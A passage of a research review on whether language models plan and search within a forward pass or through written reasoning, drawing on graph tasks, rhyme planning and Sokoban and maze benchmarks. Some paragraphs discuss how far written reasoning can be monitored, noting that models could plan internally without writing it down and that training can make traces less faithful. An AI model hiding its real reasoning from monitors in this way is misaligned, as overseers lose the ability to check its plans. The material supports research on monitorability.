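Nearly all the mechanisms described so far come from networks trained on a single task. The tree-solving and path-merging networks show that a transformer can learn to search within a forward pass. Two further claims each need their own evidence: that pretrained language models search by the same mechanisms, such as deduction heads, and that they have the same depth limits. A pretrained model might search by an entirely different method, or it might use deduction heads and still look much further ahead because it has more layers.

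### Why the findings may not carry over

Pretrained language models differ from small networks trained on graph search most in their training data. Researchers can train a small network on graphs chosen to make long searches common. A pretrained model learns mainly from ordinary text, where few predictions depend on searching several steps ahead, and it has to divide its parameters among many tasks. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that such a model may learn to plan for one kind of text but not another because planning reduces the training error more for the first.

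In most of the small models, each node is one token and every edge takes up the same number of positions, so a head can find an edge's source at a fixed distance from its target. A pretrained language model's general-purpose tokeniser may split a label such as 71 into two tokens, which the model must then combine before it can look anything up. Pretrained language models also have a causal mask, which the main network of Saparov and colleagues lacked. The mask makes it harder to merge sets of reachable nodes when the edges are listed in random order.

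A model with dozens of layers can perform longer chains of look-ups than a six-layer network, but it can also use many rough heuristics in parallel. An intervention that gives a clear result in a network with one head per layer may therefore show little in a large model.

### One task for small and large models

*The Depth Ceiling* uses the same path-finding tasks to test both a small transformer trained from scratch and pretrained models. The tasks use the star graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan, which have $k$ branches of $m$ edges each. The model has to output only the first node on the path from the centre, called the source, to the target.

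They call $k$ the branch factor and $m$ the depth. The earlier example with five arms of four nodes has $k = 5$ and $m = 4$. In a star graph, the depth equals the lookahead as Saparov and colleagues define it, because the right path and the wrong ones all have $m$ edges. Working backward from the target takes $m - 1$ look-ups. At $m = 2$ the answer is the target's neighbour, so the tests start at $m = 3$. The edges have no direction, so a network that works backward also has to avoid returning to the node it just left.

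A guess among the source's neighbours is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. To make the scores comparable, the researchers convert accuracy into skill,

$$\mathrm{Skill} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

Each combination of depth and branch factor used a fresh copy of each model, so no model could train on shallow graphs before deeper ones. A depth counts as learned if the model beats guessing, at a significance level of $10^{-5}$, for at least one of the branch factors 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. This criterion is lenient, but nearly all trained models scored close to either 0 or 1.

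| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth learned | Branch factors solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 | all |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 | all |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The pretrained models handle more branches than the small transformer, but at most two more steps of depth. The number of nodes doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4o solved 31-node graphs with ten branches of depth 3 but could not learn 13-node graphs with two branches of depth 6. Giving the small transformer up to 32 layers, more heads or longer vectors did not help it learn depth 4.

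The last column is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. GPT-4o solved depth 5 with ten branches but failed with four, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved depth 4 with ten branches but failed with two. Extra branches should not make a search easier, so success near the limit probably depends partly on chance in the training run. The amount of training also varied widely. The researchers write that more data did not help the open models, but 2,000 or 10,000 graphs is far fewer than the hundreds of millions Saparov and colleagues used.

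### Two stages of learning

The small transformer typically learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which raises accuracy to $1/k$. After that, accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at $1/k$ while the network memorised its training graphs. With ten branches, it did not complete the first stage. The pretrained models went through the same two stages but always completed the first.

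The sudden jump fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that a partly correct chain of look-ups does not reduce the error. Training on graphs of a single depth gives the model no easier version of the problem to learn first. The researchers attribute the far greater lookaheads of Saparov and colleagues' networks to training sets that included shallow graphs, from which a network could learn one step and then repeat it.

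The researchers also tested pretrained models with no further training. The strongest was the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off. Without examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.96 at depth 3, 0.86 at depth 4, 0.46 at depth 5 and 0.19 at depth 6, and it counted as beating chance up to depth 5. With three solved examples in the prompt, it reached depth 7. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the depth it could learn, because OpenAI does not offer public fine-tuning for this model.

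With prompting alone, GPT-4o scored close to chance at depth 5, but after training on 100 graphs it scored nearly perfectly for four of the five branch factors. A hundred examples seems too few to learn a search procedure from scratch, so the training more likely made the model apply operations it already had. This is an inference from its scores, because nobody outside OpenAI can examine its activations.

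### Searching deeper than in training

A model that can't learn to solve depth-6 graphs by training on them can still solve them after training on depth 5. The researchers tested the version of each model trained on the hardest graphs it had solved, using graphs of depth 3 to 10. All versions were nearly perfect up to their training depth, and all except the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat chance on deeper graphs. The larger Qwen3 did so up to depth 8, three steps beyond its training depth. The paper gives 8 as the overall maximum, but it also describes GPT-4o as staying above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be depth 9.

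On deeper graphs, the models often found the right branch but named a node too far along it. This mistake accounted for 95% of the smaller Qwen2.5's errors and never appeared in models that had failed to learn the task. (The printed definition of this error has $k$ where the description requires $m$, presumably a misprint.) The researchers conclude that the models work back from the target and stop too early.

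A possible simpler explanation for the smaller Qwen2.5 is that it learned to go back exactly two edges from the target, instead of continuing until it reached a neighbour of the source. It trained only on depth 3, where the answer is always two edges from the target, and this rule would cause the same error on every deeper graph. The published error categories don't distinguish between the two explanations. The models trained at depth 4 or 5 can't have learned a single fixed count, because they also solved shallower graphs.

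The researchers looked for backward search directly only in the small transformer. Their backtracking ratio uses the attention from the last position to the edge list, summed over all layers:

$$BR = \frac{A_{\mathrm{on}}}{A_{\mathrm{on}} + A_{\mathrm{off}}}.$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{on}}$ is the attention to edges between the source and the target, and $A_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the attention to all other edges. Evenly spread attention would give a ratio of $1/k$ for a graph with $k$ branches. At depth 4, where training failed, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly $1/k$. At depth 3 they were clearly higher for the graphs with three to five branches. With four and five branches, early layers attended to the target and later layers to edges closer and closer to the source, as deduction heads would.

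With two branches, the ratio was about one half, even though the network solved the task. The researchers suggest that the network follows one branch and chooses the other if the first does not lead to the target. The ratio is only correlational evidence, because they did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed. It also covers only the last position, so it would not capture parts of a path that the network merges elsewhere in the prompt.

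Another experiment tested whether the small transformer can compute more than it learns unaided. The researchers taught it to write out the backward path, which the pretrained models do easily even at depth 20, and then removed the written steps one by one until only the answer remained. The transformer then solved problems of depth 6 with two branches in a single forward pass, but with more branches it still failed from depth 4 onward. The researchers attribute this failure to a lack of capacity, but the training method could also be the cause.

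Pretrained models can search much deeper with a different training schedule. With Huang and colleagues' curriculum, the smallest Qwen3 model reached a lookahead of 64, even on proofs with four branches. Those proofs leave more room for shortcuts than star graphs do, but the gap between 64 and 5 is so large that the depths in the table probably reflect one way of training rather than the limit of what pretrained models can compute.

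### A rhyme chosen before the line

Evidence from inside pretrained models comes mostly from ordinary language tasks. In 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of ten behaviours of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, including rhyming. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To look for a plan, the researchers used a transcoder, an added network that approximates the feed-forward layers as sums of a few active features, each ideally tied to one concept. They found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model ended the line with other rhymes such as "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

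Because these are interventions, they show that the output depends on the features. The planned word comes seven words into the line. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

Planning a rhyme seven words ahead may also take less search than solving a star graph of depth 7, where the model has to make six look-ups, each depending on the result of the one before. The rhyme may need only one look-up at the end of the first line and a choice among words with that sound. The rest of the line can then follow from the chosen word. The Haiku result therefore shows that a model can settle on a goal early and write towards it, which is part of what Bush and colleagues required of a planning network. It does not show that the model compares several possible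 lines.

### Rhymes and articles in open models

Maar and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For two groups of rhyming words, they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines from each group and computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1).$$

Adding $s$ at a single token should switch the model from the first rhyme to the second. In nearly all models, the second rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally does.

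Steering worked best at the last word of the first line, but success there doesn't by itself show that the model plans ahead. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activation is like changing the word in the prompt, and the model could still look up a rhyme only when it needs one. To check for planning, Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, and at a similar rate for steered lines, so the earlier words in the second line had led up to that rhyme.

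The line break is a stricter place to test, because the token there has no sound of its own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes and patched activations at this position in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The rhyming word comes about eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme much better at the line break than at the tokens after it. In general text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

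In patching experiments, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, up to 63% of the generated lines took the new rhyme, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual results ranged from 40 to 90%. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero, and only patching the last word changed the rhyme. Most of the models therefore did not use the information that the probes had found.

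In the Gemma model, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information to the line break. Patching the path through all five produced new rhymes 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect, while patching single heads had no measurable effect. The first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' network similarly copies the goal to the position where the network needs it. In that network, deduction heads then start a chain of look-ups from the copied goal, but no such chain follows in Gemma.

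Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word and also to choose the preceding words so that the later word fits. They first tested this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must settle on "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article.

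They found features for the coming noun in the models' activations. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Both effects shrank greatly when all other features were held fixed, so the noun features act largely through later features that favour one of the articles. The chain has two dependent steps, from the description to the noun and from the noun to the article, but it extends only to the word after the next one.

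The same models planned little when writing couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark a line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, while they ordinarily rhymed correctly in about 60%. But the words the models wrote after this replacement made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

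This seems to contradict the result of Maar and colleagues, though differences between the tests may partly explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, where it strongly influences the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues removed it, which isolated the effect of the second line's wording. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features for a specific word that were active shortly before it, such as a feature for "night" ahead of "in the night", but these plans cover only a phrase rather than a whole line.

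### Circuit tracing on graphs

In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer transformers from scratch on synthetic graphs, as the blog post *Graph for LLM (1)* (2025) confirms. They did not trace graph search in large language models, though the paper's title and introduction may suggest this. They trained transcoders on the five-layer networks and used the transcoders to work out which tokens and features contributed to each prediction.

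In one example, the network must go from node 4 to node 7 through node 5. The trace shows it joining the edges 4–5 and 5–7 before it predicts 5. This fits path merging, but it also fits backward chaining, which would combine the same edges on a path this short. The network joined the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2 in sparser graphs, and mostly in layer 3 in denser ones. The evidence consists of attributions and counts, and no intervention tested whether changing a merged edge changes the path.

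In another experiment, they drew the training graphs as small pieces of one larger graph, so a network could either search the piece in the prompt or recall the larger graph. When the larger graph had 10 nodes, the networks learned all of it first and only later learned to keep to the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, the networks still sometimes wrote paths whose edges existed in the larger graph but not in the prompt. A network trained on randomly relabelled graphs has no fixed graph to recall, but a pretrained model that has stored many facts could mix recall and search in the same way.

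*GraphGhost* (2025) similarly traces another five-layer path-finding network. It attributes the network's choices to associations between tokens in the prompt, not to an explicit model of logical structure. This explanation does not rule out search, because a backward chain is also a series of associations between tokens.

### Recurring mechanisms or recalled patterns

The case for recall rather than search is strongest in ordinary language. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms for different planning tasks, and they expect models to develop the mechanisms for common tasks sooner. Maar and colleagues found that the two heads that matter most for rhyme in Gemma2 contribute little to answering questions. A model that has seen a stock phrase such as "in the night" often enough can produce it without search. If pretraining had produced a general search procedure, we would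 expect models to use it for more of these tasks.

However, recall can't explain success on the star graphs, because their labels are random, every branch has the same length, and the edge order carries no information. When GPT-5.4 beats chance at depth 5 without any examples, it must combine several edges it has never seen together. The errors on the right branch suggest that the fine-tuned models combine edges backward from the target, as the small networks do. A model can therefore rely on recall in most text and still chain look-ups when a prompt requires it.

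The researchers did not patch or probe the pretrained models on this task, so it is unknown whether these models use deduction heads. The Qwen models have open weights, so one could test this by giving a trained model two graphs that differ in one node on the target's branch and patching the last position after each layer. If the model uses backward chaining, nodes near the target should affect that position in early layers and nodes near the source in later ones, one step at a time. If it uses path merging, several nodes should start to affect that position at the same layer.

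The least supported claim is that the same depth limits apply to both kinds of model. The small transformer stopped at depth 3 with either eight or 32 layers, and the pretrained models stopped long before they ran out of layers. Both were limited by what they could learn from final answers at a single depth. The researchers argue that such limits make it safer to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, since a model that can't plan deeply within a forward pass has to write its plan down. That argument holds for strategies a model must discover all at once, but it is weaker when training also contains easier versions of the same problem, because the same kind of model can then learn to search much further without writing anything.

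## Written search in pretrained reasoning models

The depth limits measured on star graphs apply to models that must answer at once. A reasoning model is a pretrained model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write many intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes adds a forward pass, so in principle it can search much deeper than its layers allow in a single pass. Saparov and colleagues expected that neither larger models nor standard training would produce robust search, and their networks struggled on larger graphs even when the networks wrote out their steps. Reasoning models are far larger and are trained differently, so their results on puzzles and mazes help test that expectation.

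### Collapse on longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell gradually, then dropped to almost zero beyond a threshold that differed between models. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the threshold they began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. The paper interprets this as a fundamental limit on how their reasoning scales.

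One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the seven-disk solution in 88% of attempts, the ten-disk solution in 36%, and the fifteen-disk solution almost never. A collapse in accuracy can therefore come from rare errors in a very long answer. Such a collapse is weak evidence about search ability, because a simple recursive rule gives every move without exploration. At three tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution alone would take almost 100,000 tokens.

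### Corridors with nothing to search

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a single corridor, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction, so the answer is one letter repeated the right number of times. The study used corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations and ran each map eight times. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B received the rules and one solved example but no tools, and had a limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the solution exactly.

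Accuracy fell sharply when the solution required more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues describe this as a constraint on forward planning, but they attribute most of the errors to miscounting. If a model miscounts each square with probability $p$, its chance of getting a corridor of $\ell$ squares right is about

$$(1-p)^{\ell}.$$

With $p = 2\%$, the formula gives an accuracy of 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. It does not quite fit the results, because accuracy stayed fairly high on short corridors before it dropped, whereas a constant error rate would lower it steadily from the start. The risk of miscounting probably rises with length. GPT-5-mini also did unusually well at about 50 squares, and the researchers suspect memorisation.

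The token limit directly explains few of these failures. In correct answers, each extra square added only 30 to 51 tokens on average, so 100 squares would add about 5,000 at most. On long corridors, the models often reached the limit, but mainly because they got stuck repeating the same move or piece of reasoning. Monti and colleagues compare this to a search that keeps no record of visited states. But a corridor has no branches to revisit, so the repetition could also be a general failure in producing long text.

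A second experiment gave GPT-5-mini access to a conventional planning program. The model described the map in a formal planning language, and the program searched for the solution. This improved accuracy only modestly. The model wrote invalid syntax just seven times across all four runs of the 80 maps, so the program usually solved the problem it received, but the model had often given the corridor the wrong length. Vertical corridors caused more errors than horizontal ones. Since the program did all the searching, the remaining errors must come from how the model read and described the map.

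### Separating perception, rules, tracking and planning

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GridProbe to find out where models fail. It has 225 Sokoban levels with one to three boxes on boards of 6×6 to 10×10 squares, including the outer wall. The reference solutions have 2 to 67 moves, with a median of 19. Each model receives every board once as an image and once as text.

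The researchers also gave the models four simpler tasks, which they call probes, though these are ordinary questions, not classifiers trained on activations. The models must name the object on a marked square, give that square's row and column, predict the result of one move, and track the player's position over 5 to 20 moves. They must then solve whole levels, either by writing the full plan in one answer or by playing interactively, with at most three moves between board updates. The table shows the percentage correct with text input, then with image input.

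| Task | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 98.3 / 94.3 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 44.2 | 27.5 / 62.1 |
| Locate the square | 99.2 / 89.7 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 83.3 / 23.3 | 81.2 / 29.6 |
| Predict one move | 98.2 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 81.0 / 50.0 | 28.7 / 28.7 |
| Track the player | 86.7 / 87.9 | 99.2 / 100.0 | 60.4 / 43.1 | 2.9 / 1.7 |
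| Solve, full plan | 66.2 / 61.8 | 80.0 / 82.2 | 8.9 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Solve interactively | 85.3 / 81.3 | 84.0 / 87.1 | 32.4 / 5.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

These scores are much higher than those of earlier reasoning models. Monti and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, without a planning program, solved about 10 to 12% of a different set of Sokoban levels. The GridProbe protocol does not mention code or other tools for the models, but it does not explicitly rule them out.

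GPT-6.1's accuracy first drops clearly when it has to track the player's position, but its small error rate on single moves could also matter. If it predicted each move correctly 98.2% of the time, it would get all 19 moves of a median-length solution right in only 71% of cases, not far above its 66.2% for full plans. This estimate is rough because most of the single-move questions involve blocked moves, which are rare in a good plan. Gemini 3.8 Flash made almost no errors on the simpler tasks but still failed on a fifth of the levels. The tracking and single-move tests may miss some tracking errors, because for these two models they used only the two smaller board sizes, and the tracking test covered the player's position but not the boxes'.

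Interactive play reduces the need to track the board, because the model receives its correct state after at most three moves. Both models still failed 13 to 19% of the levels, and 131 of their 140 failed attempts ended in a deadlock, a position from which the level can't be solved. The models have learned the rules and receive an up-to-date board, so these failures are good evidence that planning is the problem. They are weaker evidence of a limit on search depth, because many deadlocks can be detected by looking one push ahead. When GPT-6.1 wrote full plans from images, 24 of its 37 deadlocks came from pushing a box into a corner or against a wall, which a model could avoid by checking the result of each push.

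Zhang and colleagues name planning as the main weakness of any model that passes their tests for rules and perception, so they identify it by elimination and do not measure it directly. They list it as Gemini 3.8 Flash's main weakness on their maze task, even though the model solved every maze interactively. The drop in accuracy as boxes are added is more direct evidence. With text input, GPT-6.1 wrote a correct full plan for 77.3% of levels with one box and 53.3% of levels with three. More boxes mean longer plans and more pushes that cannot be undone, so the drop fits a planning limit, but longer plans also leave more room for tracking errors.

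### When the board is the problem

A model can score poorly because it misperceives the input, as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did with images. It located squares correctly in 83.3% of cases from text but only 23.3% from images. Adding row and column numbers along the image's border raised the image score to 75.4%, so the model was mainly failing to count rows and columns. When it played levels interactively from images, the border numbers raised its success rate from 5.8% to 18.7%.

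The researchers then kept the language part of the model fixed and trained the part that processes images on 20,000 questions about reading boards, none of which involved moves or plans. Interactive success with images rose from 5.8% to 20.4%, and the share of mazes solved in one answer rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, although the training contained no mazes. Most of the remaining Sokoban failures were deadlocks, whose number barely changed, so the model also had a planning weakness that its low scores had partly hidden.

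Newer models have a milder form of the same problem. On maze images with flat colours and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of the marked squares, compared with 88.8% when the rows and columns were numbered. Models can have similar difficulty with text. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct named the marked object in 27.5% of cases when the mark was in a second grid, and in 85.8% when it was in the board itself.

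After Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was trained on 8,000 levels with solutions from a search program, its interactive success rate with text input fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. During training, its error in predicting unseen solutions kept falling, but the share of levels it solved also fell, from 7% to 3%. This agrees with the results from small networks that learned only from finished paths. It is limited evidence about standard training because the training was short and the model had only 8 billion parameters.

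### Correct routes and the methods behind them

GridProbe's mazes are the closest match to the graph tasks, because each square is a node and an edge joins each pair of neighbouring open squares. The 225 mazes have shortest paths of 2 to 17 moves. With text input, GPT-6.1 solved 82.2% in one answer and 96.4% interactively, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98.7% in one answer and 100% interactively.

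These scores do not measure how far the models search. As Saparov and colleagues define it, lookahead can't exceed the length of the path to the goal, so no maze needs a lookahead of more than 17, and most probably need less. Their small networks learned to handle lookaheads of up to 20 in a single forward pass. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering has many more steps available, so these mazes are not a demanding test.

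The scores do not identify the method either, since forward and backward searches can find the same route. In the interactive version, a model can solve a maze by trial and error, because it is allowed up to three times as many moves as the shortest path. If the shortest path has ten moves, the model could follow a wrong corridor for ten squares, walk back, and still reach the exit with its last ten moves. Trial and error works less well in Sokoban because a bad push is permanent, which may explain part of the gap between the two games. With a code tool, a model could also write and run a standard search program, and its score would then measure programming.

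Distinguishing these methods would require mazes on which they behave differently. For example, if a maze has many branches at the start but only one way back from the exit, a forward search should take many more steps than a backward one. Comparing how much a model writes on such mazes and on their reversed versions would suggest which direction it searches in, provided that the length of its reasoning reflects the length of its search.

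### Planning one step at a time

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, suggest that models fail on long plans because they have to find the relevant information in an ever longer text. Attention weights sum to one, so irrelevant tokens take weight away from relevant ones even if each irrelevant token gets a low score. In their simplified model, the total weight on the relevant tokens after $t$ steps is

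$$\frac{r e^{\Delta}}{r e^{\Delta} + \rho t},$$

where $r$ is the number of relevant tokens, $\rho$ is the number of irrelevant tokens added per step, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their attention scores. With $r = \rho = 10$ and $\Delta = 5$, this weight is only 13% after 1,000 steps. With $\Delta = 10$, it is still 96%, so the severity of the problem depends on how clearly the model separates the two kinds of token. Their proof that errors eventually approach chance assumes one attention layer, a fixed $\Delta$ and unlimited text.

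Their remedy is to keep the plan in external memory and give the model only one instruction per call. In each call, the model writes any new instructions, any moves to make, and the position of the next instruction to read. In the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, the first instruction is to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3. The model replaces it with three others: move two disks from peg 1 to peg 2, move the largest disk to peg 3, and move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. The full seven-move solution takes ten calls.

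They trained small transformers from scratch on these steps. When 5% of the steps for 1 to 15 disks were held back from training, the transformers solved 92% of the problems on average. When 50% were held back, they solved 41%. Most failures came from arithmetic errors in calculating the positions of instructions. When a separate module did this arithmetic, the transformers solved every problem.

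In another version, the memory is a stack, so the network always reads the top instruction and needs no positions. Trained with 15% of the instructions held out, it solved all problems with up to 20 disks. The 20-disk solution has 1,048,575 moves, but producing it is less difficult than it seems, because the way the stack is defined allows at most 240 different instructions for 20 disks. The network always chooses the most probable token, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same instruction. If it gets every instruction right once, it can't make a mistake later in the plan.

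They also used the stack version for depth-first search in mazes with exactly one path between any two squares. At each call, the network lists the squares the search can visit next, and a program keeps them on the stack and chooses which to expand. The combined system solved all 300 test searches on 11×11 and 21×21 mazes and 149 of 150 on 31×31 mazes, where the searches generated 242 nodes on average.

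Qwen3.5-9B, a pretrained model about 778 times larger than the trained network, solved none of the mazes, with or without written reasoning. In two settings, it replaced the trained network in the same procedure, with either no example or one. In a third, it planned in the ordinary way, with all earlier steps still in its context. Most failures came at the first step. Written reasoning often led it to write long corrections that introduced more errors.

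The comparison doesn't show that the short context made the difference, because Qwen also had it in two of the three settings and the small network had trained on exactly this task and format. The test measures whether Qwen can follow a prescribed procedure, not whether it can solve a maze in its own way. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model of similar size, solved 48.9% of GridProbe's smaller mazes in one answer when given them as text.

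The trained network learned the individual steps of a search, while the stack decided where to continue after a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network instead uses its own written trace to find the way back. Futuhi and Sturtevant's small network also didn't learn a general method. They report that it failed on mazes with open areas, and that a single unfamiliar block number was enough to make planning fail in Blocksworld. Their results show that training can teach a transformer reliable search steps when the task is broken up for it, but this falls short of the robust search that Saparov and colleagues had in mind.

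### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A reasoning model's text could be the search that finds the answer, or it could record only part of a search done within forward passes. The model could also have determined the answer before writing the text. Switching the reasoning off is a simple way to check whether it matters. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, when testing how well it predicts the result of one Sokoban move. It was right in 85.7% of cases with reasoning and 22.3% without, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

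Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning, got 28.7% on the same text task, while the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model got 81.0%. Written reasoning therefore helped more here than a fourfold increase in size. But the task involves no search beyond a single move, and the comparison can't show whether the model uses the content of its reasoning or only the extra computation.

Changing the content of a model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence that the text influences the answer. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted unhelpful text into the reasoning of several models. The models could identify such text when asked, but had trouble recovering when it appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models were more easily distracted by short, irrelevant insertions. These tests used reasoning questions and attempts to bypass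 safety rules, so they do not show that a model solving a maze gets its route from the steps it writes.

In some of the small networks trained on mazes, reinforcement learning made the traces less valid even as the plans improved. That training rewarded only the final answer, as reinforcement learning for reasoning models often does, so the written steps of reasoning models could become less valid as their answers improve. The length of the written reasoning is also a poor guide to its quality. In SokoBench, wrong answers grew by 55 to 86 tokens for each square added to the corridor, while correct ones grew by 30 to 51.

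As with the small networks, editing the written steps would directly test whether the answer depends on them. In the tree with branches A→B→D→E and A→C→F→G, a model looking for G might write that B leads only to E and that C leads to F and then G. Researchers could change this text to say that C leads to a dead end and B leads to G, then let the model continue. If it answers B, the answer depends on the written search. If it answers C without comment, it has probably found the route within its forward passes or checked the prompt again. Repeating the test on graphs with greater lookahead would help separate these cases, because a model that can find the route without writing should lose that ability as the lookahead grows. The test requires a model whose reasoning researchers can edit, such as DeepSeek R1 or the open Qwen models.
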